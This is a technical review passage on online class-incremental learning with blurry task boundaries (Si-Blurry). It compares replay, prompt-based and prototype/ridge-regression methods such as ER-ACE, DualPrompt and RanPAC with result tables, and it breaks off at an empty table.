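The 2023 baseline's 10.42% also appears to understate how well a fine-tuned backbone can perform on the stream. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network with a learning rate of 0.00005, a hundredth of the 0.005 they give for other baselines, and finished at 62.06%. The smaller steps may explain only part of the gain, because they also made three updates per batch and say they applied the batch mask to their methods generally.

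### What happens when classes recur

Moon and colleagues argue that a randomly changing mix of classes worsens forgetting both within and between tasks. But there is reason to expect less forgetting for any class that keeps coming back, because the gradient from each new image of it pushes its logit up again. This has the same effect as replay without needing stored images.

In the sketched stream, about 37,100 images follow the first task. None of them belong to a disjoint class from that task, while about 40 belong to a blurry class. These 40 have a disproportionately large effect. If the network's probability for "horse" on a horse picture has fallen to 0.1, that picture raises the horse logit in proportion to 0.9. A truck picture with a horse probability of 0.05 lowers it in proportion to 0.05, so it takes about 18 truck pictures like this to cancel one horse picture.

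Even though the class recurs, the model will still predict it too rarely. Forty images are about 0.1% of the later training data, and by the balance rule, training pushes the class's average predicted probability towards that share. In a test set with 100 equally common classes, the class's share is 1%.

Experiments with replay mostly support this expectation. *CBA* tested four replay methods on CIFAR-10, first with disjoint tasks and then with 10% of each task's data exchanged. With 200 stored images, plain replay's final accuracy rose from 35.21% to 44.15%, and its forgetting score fell from 50.28 to 40.33 points. All four methods gained between 2.9 and 9.1 points of final accuracy with both 200 and 500 stored images, and forgetting fell in seven of the eight comparisons.

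Caccia and colleagues varied the overlap more finely. They gave each CIFAR-10 class its own peak time in the stream and let it fade in and out around that peak, then widened the overlap between neighbouring classes. The table gives final accuracy with 20 stored images per class.

| Average number of classes in a batch of 10 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 23.1% | 25.7% | 26.3% | 31.1% | 34.4% |
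| ER-ACE | 32.8% | 36.2% | 36.8% | 41.7% | 44.5% |

Two other replay methods also gained about 14 points each from one end of the range to the other. Here a class overlaps with its neighbours for longer, rather than returning after a long absence as it can in Si-Blurry. Each batch therefore contains more classes together, and less time has passed since the older ones were last seen.

In one comparison in the same paper, however, plain replay did better when classes arrived in disjoint pairs than when they changed gradually. With about two classes per batch in both streams and the same kind of image augmentation, it reached 40.3% on the pairs and 25.7% on the gradual stream. The paper's main results give 32.1% for the gradual stream. This may be because the gradual stream introduces classes one at a time and is dominated by a single class when it ends, while the pairs arrive evenly mixed.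 Overlap helps when everything else stays the same, but a gradual stream is not always easier than one with clean breaks.

### Varying the share of disjoint classes

On Si-Blurry, the disjoint class ratio sets how many classes never return. Moon and colleagues tested DualPrompt and their own method, MVP, on CIFAR-100 at three values of this ratio. Yan and colleagues later ran the same test with the batch mask, and Park and colleagues ran it with their own method, SinglePrompt, which also uses the mask. None of these runs stored images.

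| Method and source | Final accuracy at 0 / 50 / 100% disjoint | Anytime accuracy at 0 / 50 / 100% disjoint |
|---|---|---|
| DualPrompt, Moon and colleagues | 72.31 / 56.82 / 48.68 | 68.85 / 67.07 / 71.45 |
| DualPrompt, Yan and colleagues | 77.52 / 76.62 / 75.94 | 72.16 / 76.04 / 81.12 |
| MVP, Moon and colleagues | 73.83 / 62.59 / 53.40 | 67.86 / 68.10 / 73.35 |
| MVP, Yan and colleagues | 74.94 / 63.22 / 56.17 | 67.10 / 67.74 / 74.92 |
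| SinglePrompt, Park and colleagues | 88.15 / 87.53 / 86.89 | 83.26 / 85.58 / 89.63 |

In the 2023 runs, DualPrompt's final accuracy was highest when the stream was fully blurry and lowest, by almost 24 points, when it was fully disjoint, with clean breaks between groups of classes. The result at 0% is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 9.19 points over five runs, but the drop is much larger than that.

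With the batch mask, DualPrompt lost less than two points. This is expected from the gradient, because later images keep lowering a disjoint class's score and none of its own images raise it again. Blocking that decrease removes most of the class's disadvantage. The two sets of DualPrompt runs also differ in batch size and number of updates, but these differences seem to matter less, because MVP was run in the same later set-up and still lost almost 19 points. MVP's final accuracy at the default ratio was about the same with the mask (63.22%) as without it (63.96%), so the mask evidently did not protect it.

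On ImageNet-R, DualPrompt's final accuracy changed little with the ratio in the later runs (42.34%, 40.80% and 41.42%). A blurry stream therefore helps only slightly once a method protects absent classes, and it does not help on every dataset.

Anytime accuracy moves the other way in most of these runs because the ratio also changes how many classes the model must handle early on. In a fully disjoint stream, the model has to tell apart only about 20 classes during the first task. In a fully blurry one, nearly all 100 appear during the first task, about 80 of them only as minor classes, so early scores are low. In DualPrompt's later runs, final accuracy is about five points above anytime accuracy at 0% disjoint and about five points below it at 100%.

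### Scattering more of the images

The blurry sample ratio sets how many images of the blurry classes appear outside their home task. If these recurring images act as replay, a higher ratio should help. In Yan and colleagues' CIFAR-100 runs, it helped most methods slightly. As the ratio rose from 10% to 50%, L2P went from 79.11% to 80.31%, DualPrompt from 76.62% to 77.13%, and MISA from 80.75% to 82.51%. FlyPrompt fell from 86.76% to 86.31%, which is within the variation between runs. On CUB-200, which has few images per class, all six methods they tested improved, and MISA improved the most, from 60.20% to 66.84%.

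Methods without an effective mask did worse on CIFAR-100 when the ratio was high. MVP rose from 63.22% to 65.71% at a ratio of 30%, then fell to 58.11% at 50%. In Moon and colleagues' runs, DualPrompt rose from 56.82% to 59.47% and then fell to 49.93% at the same ratios.

Training on recurring (blurry) classes may be making the model forget the disjoint classes, which do not return. At a ratio of 50%, each later task contains about 2,500 scattered images of blurry classes, compared with 500 at the default. These images help the model retain the blurry classes, but each one also lowers the model's scores for disjoint classes from earlier tasks. This would also explain why the mask makes the difference, since a masked update leaves the scores of absent classes alone however often the others recur. Reporting accuracy separately for disjoint and blurry classes would test this explanation.

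### Deciding when to start, freeze or separate parameters

Blurring makes it harder to organise a model around tasks. When tasks are disjoint, a method that keeps one set of prompts per task links each class to exactly one set. Yan and colleagues note that a blurry class corresponds to several sets, because its images appear in several tasks. If trucks mainly belong to the first task, a truck image that arrives during the third task still trains the third set. At test time, the method may choose either set for a truck.

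Learning which key to choose also becomes harder. Park and colleagues explain that a method with task labels can train a specific key on each task's images. Without task labels, the method picks the key closest to the image and moves that key closer, so a poor early match can reinforce itself.

Some replay methods also depend on task boundaries. Caccia and colleagues left two methods, MIR and SS-IL, out of their gradual-stream experiment because both require the current task label. SS-IL trains old and new classes separately, so it needs a definite list of the new classes. In the experiments with sharp task boundaries, such methods also used the task label to delay replay until the second task, so that they did not overfit the few examples in memory.

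Not knowing when a task changes did little harm in the fixed-interval test described earlier, and even perfect timing would not protect the output layer. Yan and colleagues point out that when all the prompt sets share one output layer, it keeps adapting to later data and can stop matching the features that an early, frozen set still produces.

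## How far does replaying stored images go?

Replay counters the downward push on absent classes by training on some of their stored images again. The simplest version, experience replay (ER), keeps a buffer of fixed size and repeats four steps until the stream ends.

1. Take a small group of new images from the stream.
2. Draw the same number of old images at random from the buffer.
3. Update the model on the combined batch with the ordinary cross-entropy loss.
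4. Decide which new images to store, and which old ones to delete to make room.

*Supplementary Materials for Online Class Incremental Learning on Stochastic Blurry Task Boundary* describes splitting each batch evenly between new and stored images, so a batch of 32 has 16 of each.

This kind of replay reduces the bias against old classes but doesn't remove it. If horses no longer appear in the stream but still make up 1% of the buffer, they are 0.5% of the training images. By the balance rule, the model's average probability for "horse" then tends towards 0.5%, which is better than zero but half the 1% that would be correct for 100 equally common classes.

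### Filling the buffer without task boundaries

ER usually fills its buffer by reservoir sampling. The first M images fill the buffer's M slots. For each later image, the nth to arrive overall, the program draws a random whole number k from 1 to n. If k is at most M, the new image replaces the one in slot k. Otherwise the program discards the new image once the model has trained on it.

The new image enters the buffer with probability M/n. Suppose every earlier image was in the buffer with probability M/(n − 1). The new image displaces any particular stored image with probability 1/n, so a stored image survives with probability (n − 1)/n. An earlier image is therefore still there with probability

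M/(n − 1) × (n − 1)/n = M/n,

the same as for the new one. The rule uses only the running count n, so it needs no task number and no advance knowledge of how long the stream will be. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, chose it over the common practice of sampling from each task separately because it works without boundaries.

The drawback is that the buffer copies the stream's imbalance. In the five-task stream described earlier, about 12,900 images have arrived by the end of the first task. A buffer of 500 then holds about 19 images of each disjoint class seen so far. A minor class with ten images has 0.4 slots on average, and about two thirds of such classes have no stored image.

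A full CIFAR-100 stream contains 500 training images per class. A buffer of 500 images holds about 5 per class, or 1% of the training set, and a buffer of 2,000 holds about 20 per class, or 4%. Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet-R have twice as many classes, so the same buffers hold an average of 2.5 and 10 images per class.

### Variants that change the loss

DER++, by Buzzega and colleagues, stores each image together with the logits that the model gave it on arrival. The loss is

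L = ℓ(stream) + α ‖z′ − h(x′)‖² + β ℓ(y″, h(x″)),

where ℓ is cross-entropy, h(x) gives the model's current logits, x′ is a stored image with stored logits z′, and x″ is another stored image with label y″. The middle term penalises the model for drifting from its old outputs. Those outputs carry more information than a label. For a horse picture, they might include a fairly high score for "cow" and a very low one for "truck", and matching them preserves these relations. The last term is ordinary replay. Buzzega and colleagues added it because, after a sudden change in the stream, the buffer may take in logits with a strong bias towards earlier tasks.

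ER-ACE stores only images and labels, but treats new and stored images differently. Kang and colleagues write its loss as

L = ℓ(buffer images | all classes seen) + ℓ(incoming images | classes in the incoming batch),

where the classes after the bar are the ones that enter the softmax. If the incoming images are all trucks and tractors, a truck picture competes only with "tractor" and cannot lower the score for "horse". The model learns to separate trucks from horses through the stored images. A batch mask resembles this, but applies one list of classes to the whole batch and also works without a buffer.

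### Variants that change what the buffer keeps

Gradient-based sample selection, which Aljundi and colleagues introduced in 2019, favours images whose gradients point in different directions. If two truck pictures would change the weights in almost the same way, storing both wastes a memory slot. The method needs no task boundaries, but Buzzega and colleagues report that it runs very slowly. The main Si-Blurry comparisons do not include it.

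Rainbow Memory looks for a mixture of typical and borderline images. Bang and colleagues make several altered copies of each image, for example by shifting its colours or cutting out a patch, and let the model classify them all. The image's uncertainty is

u(x) = 1 − (votes for the most common answer) / (number of copies).

If the model classifies nine of ten copies as "horse", the uncertainty is 0.1. If the most common label is assigned to only four copies, it is 0.6. The method sorts the images of each class by uncertainty and selects them at regular intervals, so with 500 candidates and five slots it keeps every hundredth image. It also augments the images heavily during training, in part by pasting a patch of one image into another and mixing their labels in proportion.

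CLIB, by Koh and colleagues, estimates how much training on each stored image lowers the loss. When the buffer is full, it deletes the least useful image from the class with the most stored images. It also draws its training batches only from the buffer, so a new image influences the model only if it is stored in the buffer first. This keeps the batches balanced even when one or two classes dominate the stream.

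### Results on a frozen backbone

Moon and colleagues ran ER, Rainbow Memory and CLIB on Si-Blurry, and Kang and colleagues added DER++ and ER-ACE. All five methods use the same frozen ViT. The table gives their final accuracy with 500 and with 2,000 stored images, next to the linear probing baseline.

| Method | CIFAR-100 (500 / 2,000) | Tiny-ImageNet (500 / 2,000) | ImageNet-R (500 / 2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
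| Linear probing, no buffer | 23.07 | 21.97 | 16.87 |
| ER | 60.68 / 71.81 | 40.60 / 55.07 | 28.85 / 38.13 |
| DER++ | 65.63 / 65.68 | 46.03 / 56.81 | 31.53 / 36.06 |
| ER-ACE | 72.07 / 74.75 | 56.82 / 58.40 | 36.59 / 40.49 |
| Rainbow Memory | 23.94 / 65.51 | 7.43 / 44.55 | 4.14 / 24.25 |
| CLIB | 67.16 / 72.09 | 48.97 / 56.87 | 29.51 / 35.43 |

On CIFAR-100, ER's final accuracy is 38 points higher than linear probing's with 500 stored images and 49 points higher with 2,000. Both methods use the same backbone, so this is close to a direct measure of how much replay helps the output layer, although Moon and colleagues took each existing method's settings, such as its learning rate, from its original paper. Anytime accuracy rises less, from 49.69% with linear probing to 65.57% with 500 images and 69.86% with 2,000, presumably because linear probing has forgotten less earlier in the stream.

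Replay achieved much less when the backbone was not frozen. EWC++, a variant of elastic weight consolidation, fine-tuned the whole ViT with the same buffers and reached only 25.62% and 46.93% on CIFAR-100. A smaller learning rate might have helped, as it did when Yan and colleagues fine-tuned without a buffer.

ER-ACE has the highest final accuracy in every column. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, it does slightly better with 500 stored images than ER does with 2,000, so changing the loss raised accuracy about as much as quadrupling the memory. Its lead over ER on CIFAR-100 shrinks from 11 points to 3 with the larger buffer.

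Memorisation could explain why ER improves so much with a larger buffer, even though stored images make up half of every batch at both buffer sizes. With only five horse images in the buffer, the model soon classifies all five with near certainty, and they stop raising the horse logit. Incoming truck images can still lower the score of horse images that the model has not memorised. Twenty horse images are harder to memorise and cover more of the class. ER-ACE prevents incoming truck images from lowering the horse score, so it depends less on the number of stored horses. Nobody has tested this explanation on Si-Blurry.

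DER++ beats ER by five points on CIFAR-100 with 500 stored images, but it does not improve with the larger buffer, where it trails ER by six points. Its lead also shrank in *CBA*'s CIFAR-10 runs with blurred task boundaries, from 5.1 points with 200 stored images to 1.4 with 500.

The stored logits may be the cause. In a single pass, DER++ records an image's logits before the model has trained on that image, when the model may have learned almost nothing about a minor class. The method then keeps training the model to match these poor outputs. Buzzega and colleagues found that recording logits partway through training did no harm, but they made 50 passes over each CIFAR-10 task, so a better-trained network would have produced many of the logits in their buffer.

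Whether DER++ outperforms ER also depends on how abruptly the classes change. In the CIFAR-10 streams that Caccia and colleagues built with gradually overlapping classes, DER++ scored five to six points higher than ER when a batch mixed two to four classes on average. It scored 2.8 points lower than ER when classes came one at a time, as one would expect if sudden changes leave biased logits in the buffer.

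CLIB's importance-based memory helps most when few images are stored. It leads ER by 6.5 points on CIFAR-100 with 500 images, but by only 0.3 with 2,000, which is within the variation between runs. On ImageNet-R with 2,000 images, it scores 2.7 points below ER. Bang and colleagues had already observed that many selection rules barely improve on random sampling despite their extra computation. CLIB needs considerable computation because it runs the model on individual samples to estimate their importance. With 2,000 stored images, a training step takes 11.59 seconds with CLIB and 0.91 with DualPrompt, according to the supplement.

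### Why Rainbow Memory fails here

The results for Rainbow Memory do not show how well its method of choosing images works. That method sorts each class by uncertainty, which requires all the images of a task at once, and an online method never has them all at once. According to the supplement, Moon and colleagues therefore filled the buffer by reservoir sampling and kept only Rainbow Memory's training process, in the form Koh and colleagues had used. That process does most of its learning from the buffer when a task ends.

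With 500 stored images, replay finished at 23.94% on CIFAR-100, about level with linear probing. Moon and colleagues believe that replay overfits the buffer, an explanation they proposed for Tiny-ImageNet, where 500 images have to represent 100,000 and final accuracy was 7.43%. The other results are consistent with this, since accuracy rises steeply with the number of stored images per class on every dataset. But they did not test it, and overfitting alone seems a weak explanation for the low CIFAR-100 score. The backbone is frozen, and five images per class should show at least roughly where each class lies in its feature space.

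Too little training would produce the same pattern. One pass over 500 images is only 16 batches of 32, compared with 63 for 2,000 images. Accuracy on the stored images would help distinguish overfitting from too little training. It would be near 100% if the model had overfitted them and low if it had trained too little.

### What replay adds to prompts

Prompt methods can use the same buffers, so that stored images train the prompts as well as the output layer. The next table gives final accuracy with no buffer and with buffers of 500 and 2,000 images. A dash marks a combination the papers do not report. MVP and MISA are prompt methods designed for blurred streams, and SinglePrompt uses the same prompt for every image. MISA and SinglePrompt apply the batch mask.

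| Method | CIFAR-100 (0 / 500 / 2,000) | Tiny-ImageNet (0 / 500 / 2,000) | ImageNet-R (0 / 500 / 2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 41.63 / – / – | 35.05 / 56.58 / 68.73 | 19.55 / – / – |
| DualPrompt | 56.82 / – / 80.72 | 48.72 / 62.12 / 72.09 | 29.24 / – / 37.96 |
| MVP | 62.59 / 79.32 / 84.42 | 52.78 / 65.19 / 74.34 | 31.96 / 44.17 / 50.54 |
| MISA | 80.98 / 82.27 / 85.32 | 74.84 / 69.91 / 76.41 | 43.92 / 47.48 / 53.62 |
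| SinglePrompt | 87.53 / 85.61 / 88.34 | 82.87 / 74.45 / 81.67 | 58.88 / 53.45 / 59.87 |

Prompts and replay work well together on two of the datasets. With 2,000 stored images, DualPrompt's final accuracy is 9 points higher than ER's on CIFAR-100 and 17 points higher on Tiny-ImageNet. On ImageNet-R, both reach about 38%, so DualPrompt's prompts added nothing to final accuracy there once the output layer had enough stored images to train on.

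L2P, DualPrompt and MVP, which lack an effective mask, gain between 9 and 34 points from replaying 2,000 stored images. MISA gains between 2 and 10, and SinglePrompt moves about one point up or down. Kang and colleagues believe that MVP benefits more than MISA because MVP's learned mask fails to prevent forgetting, which leaves more forgetting for replay to correct.

One of their experiments supports this, although they designed it to compare masks. They ran DualPrompt with the task-level mask on ImageNet-R. Adding 500 stored images raised anytime accuracy from 48.71% to 48.99% with batches of 32, and from 48.19% to 50.26% with batches of 64. By contrast, MVP's accuracy rose from 40.60% to 49.07% with the same number of images.

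The batch mask and a large buffer also improve DualPrompt by similar amounts. On CIFAR-100, it reaches 80.72% with 2,000 stored images and no mask. With the mask and no stored images, it reached 76.62% in Yan and colleagues' runs, and a similar set of prompts reached 82.12% in Park and colleagues' runs. On ImageNet-R, Yan and colleagues' masked version scored 40.80% without a buffer, while the unmasked version scored 37.96% with 2,000 images. These comparisons are approximate because the training set-ups differ, but the mask requires no storage.

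A masked method needs replay in one situation, when images arrive one at a time. The batch mask then leaves only one class in the softmax. That class gets a probability of 1 whatever its logit, so the loss is −log 1 = 0 and the model learns nothing. Kang and colleagues found that the batch mask failed with a batch size of one, and that a buffer quickly restored its performance because the stored images bring other classes into the batch.

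A large buffer also hides differences between methods. On CIFAR-100, SinglePrompt leads DualPrompt by 31 points without stored images, but by less than 8 with 2,000.

### When stored images do harm

With a buffer of 500 images, SinglePrompt's final accuracy falls on all three datasets, by 1.9 points on CIFAR-100, 5.4 on ImageNet-R and 8.4 on Tiny-ImageNet. MISA also loses 4.9 points on Tiny-ImageNet. These are averages over five runs, and the losses of five points or more are several times the standard deviation. Park and colleagues report the decline but don't explain it.

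One hypothesis is that the prompts overfit to peculiarities of the few stored images. Because SinglePrompt uses the same prompt throughout, this would alter the features of every class. If half of each batch comes from the buffer, the model draws images from the buffer 100,000 times over the Tiny-ImageNet stream, as many as it receives from the stream. With 500 slots, each slot is therefore used about 200 times, though the image in it may change. With 2,000 slots, each is used about 50 times. The loss is smallest on CIFAR-100, where the buffer holds five images per class, and larger on the two datasets where it holds 2.5.

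Stored images might also undermine the mask. Sixteen images drawn at random from 200 equally common classes bring in about 15 classes that may be absent from the stream. New images can then lower the scores of those classes, and each class usually has only one image in the batch to counteract this. Without replay, the mask would have prevented new images from lowering those scores.

But replay should weaken the mask about as often with a buffer of 2,000 images, where SinglePrompt's final accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet recovers to 81.67%, close to the 82.87% it reaches with no buffer. The weaker mask therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and the number of different images must also matter. With 500 images, anytime accuracy drops much less than final accuracy, from 85.60% to 82.69%, so most of the harm comes late in the stream, when the same slots have to cover more classes.

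Two experiments could separate these causes. Replaying fewer stored images per batch should reduce overfitting, and applying ER-ACE's rule to the incoming images would keep them from lowering the scores of absent classes.

### Storage and privacy

Small images take little memory to store. A CIFAR-100 picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 bytes uncompressed, so 2,000 of them take about 6 megabytes. ViT-Base takes about 344 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. Storing 2,000 uncompressed images at the 224-by-224 resolution that the network uses would take about 301 megabytes, nearly as much as the model, though ordinary compression would reduce this considerably. DER++ also stores 100 logits per image, which adds only 400 bytes. The extra processing time is a more persistent problem, because replaying one old image for every new one doubles the number of images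 the model trains on.

Kang and colleagues also mention potential privacy problems with replay. A buffer keeps original images long after the model first trains on them, which may be unacceptable for medical scans or photographs that a company has promised to delete. If someone later withdraws permission to use an image, removing it from the buffer stops further replay but does not undo its effect on the trained weights.

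## What do stored class prototypes preserve?

A prototype method stores one vector for each class, normally the mean of its feature vectors so far, instead of a sample of its images. The nearest-mean classifier gives a new image the label of the closest prototype, measured by distance or cosine similarity. It has no output layer to train, so no gradient step on a truck image can lower the score for horses.

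The classifier can update a mean without keeping the images. If μ_c is the mean of the first n − 1 images of class c, and h is the feature vector of the nth, then

μ_c ← μ_c + (h − μ_c) / n.

The program stores only the prototype and the count n for each class. For 100 classes and 768-dimensional features, the prototypes take up about 0.3 megabytes, compared with 6 megabytes for 2,000 CIFAR-100 images.

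Suppose a frozen backbone turns each image into two numbers. Three horse images have features (1, 4), (3, 4) and (2, 1), and two truck images have (5, 1) and (7, 1). The table shows how the prototypes change when all the horses come first and when the classes arrive mixed.

| Step | Horses first | Horse prototype | Truck prototype | Mixed | Horse prototype | Truck prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
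| 1 | horse (1, 4) | (1, 4) | – | truck (7, 1) | – | (7, 1) |
| 2 | horse (3, 4) | (2, 4) | – | horse (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (7, 1) |
| 3 | horse (2, 1) | (2, 3) | – | horse (3, 4) | (2.5, 2.5) | (7, 1) |
| 4 | truck (5, 1) | (2, 3) | (5, 1) | truck (5, 1) | (2.5, 2.5) | (6, 1) |
| 5 | truck (7, 1) | (2, 3) | (6, 1) | horse (1, 4) | (2, 3) | (6, 1) |

Both streams end with the same prototypes, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. With fixed features, neither the order of the stream nor the position of its task boundaries can change the final classifier. In *RanPAC*, McDonnell, Gong and colleagues (2023) confirmed this for nearest-mean classifiers and more elaborate ones built on the same principle. They assigned classes to tasks at random three times, and final accuracy was identical on datasets with equal class sizes and nearly identical on the others.

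The order still matters before the stream ends. After three images of the horses-first stream, the classifier has no truck prototype, so it labels every truck "horse".

Accuracy on an old class can also fall even though its prototype has not moved. If zebras are added later, their prototype may lie closer to some horse pictures than the horse prototype does, which raises the forgetting score. A classifier built from all the images at once would make the same mistakes.

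### When the features change

This stability also means that the features never adapt to the new images, which lowers accuracy by an amount that depends on the dataset. In offline experiments with ViT-Base and ten disjoint tasks, McDonnell and colleagues got 85.1% from nearest class means on the bird photographs of CUB, not far below the 90.5% they got by fine-tuning the whole network on all the data together. On ImageNet-R, which is less like the pretraining photographs, nearest class means got 61.2% and fine-tuning got 86.6%.

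Training the backbone would improve the features but make the stored prototypes stale. Suppose later training shifts the average features of the horse pictures in the example to (5, 2) and leaves the trucks where they were. The stored horse prototype is still (2, 3). A typical horse picture is now about 3.2 from its stored prototype and only 1.4 from the truck prototype, so the classifier labels it a truck. Without any stored horse pictures, the program cannot calculate the new mean. Training the prompts makes prototypes stale in the same way.

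iCaRL, which Rebuffi and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids stale prototypes by storing images of each class and calculating the class means from them with the current network. It also penalises changes in the network's old outputs. The prototypes then follow the features, but they preserve nothing that is not already in the replay buffer, and they are less precise. The mean of five randomly chosen images has a standard error ten times as large as the mean of 500.

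CoPE, by De Lange and Tuytelaars (2021), updates its prototypes continually while the network trains. After each batch, it moves a class's prototype p a little towards the average feature b of that class in the batch:

p ← αp + (1 − α)b,

with α close to 1. Old features gradually lose their influence, which helps if they are out of date, but the result now depends on order. With α = 0.9 and one image per batch, the three horse pictures give a prototype of (1.28, 3.70) in the horses-first stream and (1.99, 1.57) in the mixed one. A class that is missing from the batches keeps its old prototype however far its features move, so CoPE also needs to replay stored images.

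In *Online Prototype Learning for Online Continual Learning*, Wei, Ye and colleagues object to any accumulation of old features because, they argue, a network trained in one pass learns shortcuts. If it has seen only airplanes in the sky and cats on grass, it may tell them apart by the colors blue and green, which become useless once birds and deer are added. Averaging such features would preserve the shortcut.

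OnPro calculates new prototypes at every step from the incoming images and the images it replays from a buffer. One part of the loss pulls each prototype towards the prototype of altered copies of the same images and pushes it away from the prototypes of other classes. OnPro also measures which classes have prototypes close together and blends more stored images from those pairs of classes into the training batches to sharpen the boundary between them. The prototypes guide training but store nothing from one step to the next, so all of OnPro's long-term memory is in the buffer and the network's weights.

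Wei and colleagues tested OnPro on disjoint tasks. The 32 images in a Si-Blurry batch may be drawn from dozens of classes, and many of these prototypes would then be the features of a single image rather than an average over several.

### Allowing for correlated features

Classifying by the nearest mean treats every feature as equally informative. Suppose the first number in the earlier example mostly reflects background brightness and has a variance of 16 within each class, while the second has a variance of only 0.25. A test picture at (5, 3) has a squared distance of 5 from the truck prototype (6, 1) and 9 from the horse prototype (2, 3), so it would be classified as a truck. Dividing each squared difference by the variance of that feature changes these distances to about 16.1 for truck and 0.6 for horse, which makes the picture much more likely to be a horse.

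Linear discriminant analysis makes this correction for all features at once, including correlations between them. It uses the class means μ_c and one covariance matrix S, and scores a feature vector f by

fᵀS⁻¹μ_c − ½ μ_cᵀS⁻¹μ_c + log π_c,

where π_c is the frequency of class c. Hayes and Kanan's streaming version (2020) updates the means and the covariance matrix as the images arrive.

The correction matters for pretrained transformers because their class means resemble one another. McDonnell and colleagues found that the average correlation between class means was more than twice as high on ImageNet-R as on the photographs used for pretraining. Removing most of the correlation raised accuracy on the training images from 64% to 75%.

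### RanPAC

RanPAC adds a random projection and replaces the covariance matrix with a simpler one. For each image it does the following.

1. Extract the feature vector f, with L = 768 numbers.
2. Calculate h = φ(Wᵀf), where W is an L × M matrix of random numbers that never changes, and φ sets negative values to zero. M is usually 10,000.
3. Add the product hhᵀ to an M × M matrix G, called the Gram matrix.
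4. Add h to c_y, the running sum for the image's class y.

When the model has to make predictions, it calculates the output weights

W_out = (G + λI)⁻¹C,

where the columns of C are the class sums, I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive constant. The score of class y for a test image is hᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹c_y.

The random projection is never trained, so learning new classes cannot damage it. Each of its M = 10,000 outputs is a random mixture of the original features, and setting negative values to zero makes the outputs respond to combinations of features. Without this step, McDonnell and colleagues got no improvement over the original features, even with a very large M.

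W_out is the solution to a standard problem, ridge regression. It minimises

‖Y − HᵀW_out‖² + λ‖W_out‖²,

where the columns of H are the vectors h of all the training images, and each row of Y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The exact minimum is (HHᵀ + λI)⁻¹HY. But HHᵀ is just the sum of hhᵀ over all images, which is G, and HY is the matrix of class sums C. One pass therefore gives exactly the weights that training on all the images together would give. A second pass would only double G and C, which has the same effect as halving λ.

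This equivalence holds for ridge regression on the same features. It does not mean that RanPAC matches joint training of the whole network, which could also improve the features.

The full RanPAC method trains a small set of extra parameters on the first task to adapt the features somewhat, then freezes them before collecting any statistics. These parameters can be prompts, so RanPAC is one way to combine prompts with prototypes. McDonnell and colleagues measured each part's contribution in the offline experiments with ten disjoint tasks.

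| Classifier | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest mean | 83.4% | 61.2% | 85.1% |
| With Gram matrix | 87.0% | 67.6% | 86.8% |
| With Gram matrix and random projection | 89.0% | 71.8% | 88.7% |
| Full RanPAC, with tuning on the first task | 92.2% | 77.9% | 90.3% |
| Softmax output layer trained on all classes together | 87.9% | 72.0% | 88.7% |

Each part helps on all three datasets. With the Gram matrix and the projection, the frozen features do about as well as an output layer trained by gradient descent on all the classes together. DualPrompt scored 84.1%, 71.0% and 68.5%.

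Tuning on the first task makes the method partly dependent on the stream again, because the features are tuned to whichever classes came first. CIFAR-100 accuracy was 92.4% with five tasks and 90.8% with twenty, where the first task has only five classes.

The choice of λ can also depend on the stream. McDonnell and colleagues choose it after each task by holding out a fifth of that task's images and trying 17 values. A stream without tasks has no natural point for this, so they suggest keeping a short queue of the newest images for choosing λ.

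### GACL and classes that return

Inverting a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix before every prediction would be slow. A related family of methods stores the inverse itself, R = (G + λI)⁻¹, and updates it with each new group of images. If the rows of X are the projected features of the new images and Y holds their labels, the output weights change by

W_out ← W_out + RXᵀ(Y − XW_out),

where R is the updated inverse. The bracket is the error that the current weights make on the new images, so the formula corrects the weights in proportion to that error.

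The earlier methods in this family assumed disjoint tasks, so when new images arrived, they filled in labels only for new classes. A horse picture that returned in a later task would count as "not horse" and push the horse score down. *GACL* (2024) adds the missing labels for classes the model has already seen, and proves that the resulting weights equal those of joint training even when classes recur. RanPAC's running sums need no such correction, because a returning horse picture adds to the horse sum. Yan and colleagues also prove that sums of this kind give the same solution as ridge regression on all the data at once.

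Leaving out the added labels lowered GACL's final accuracy on Si-Blurry CIFAR-100 from 70.31% to 47.30%. Accuracy fell much less on Tiny-ImageNet (62.68% to 60.13%) and ImageNet-R (42.22% to 41.67%). The 60.13% and 41.67% figures may be unreliable, since *GACL* lists the same two scores for a blurry sample ratio of 30%.

*GACL* also compares its method with prompts, replay and streaming discriminant analysis. All methods use a frozen transformer smaller than ViT-Base, pretrained on 611 ImageNet classes that do not overlap with CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet. The classes in these two datasets are therefore new to the backbone, which is one reason the scores are lower than elsewhere. The table gives anytime and final accuracy.

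| Method | Stored images | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | none | 42.68 / 28.59 | 41.67 / 24.78 | 30.21 / 18.01 |
| DualPrompt | none | 41.34 / 22.74 | 39.16 / 20.42 | 30.44 / 16.07 |
| MVP | none | 45.07 / 39.94 | 46.43 / 28.21 | 35.77 / 22.06 |
| Streaming discriminant analysis | none | 53.00 / 61.79 | 49.17 / 53.13 | 33.11 / 39.02 |
| GACL | none | 57.99 / 70.31 | 63.14 / 62.68 | 41.68 / 42.22 |
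| ER | 2,000 | 56.17 / 55.60 | 55.69 / 41.10 | 39.31 / 32.09 |
| MVP with replay | 2,000 | 60.62 / 64.30 | 61.15 / 51.12 | 47.16 / 42.05 |

GACL's final accuracy matches or exceeds that of every other method, including those that store 2,000 images. Its lead of almost 48 points over DualPrompt on CIFAR-100 is weak evidence about prompts, because the prompt methods followed Moon and colleagues' original set-up, in which DualPrompt has no batch mask. In Yan and colleagues' runs, DualPrompt with the mask and a larger backbone came within about a point of a RanPAC classifier on frozen features.

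### Strong at the end, weak on the way

Yan and colleagues adapted RanPAC to Si-Blurry in three ways that differ in how they treat the backbone during the first task. The first version freezes the backbone from the start and stores the features of all first-task images. The second fine-tunes the backbone on the first task without storing features, then fits the ridge classifier on the resulting features. The third fine-tunes the backbone and collects features at the same time, so its Gram matrix mixes features from different stages of training. The table gives CIFAR-100 accuracy and the standard deviation over five runs.

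| Backbone during the first task | Anytime accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
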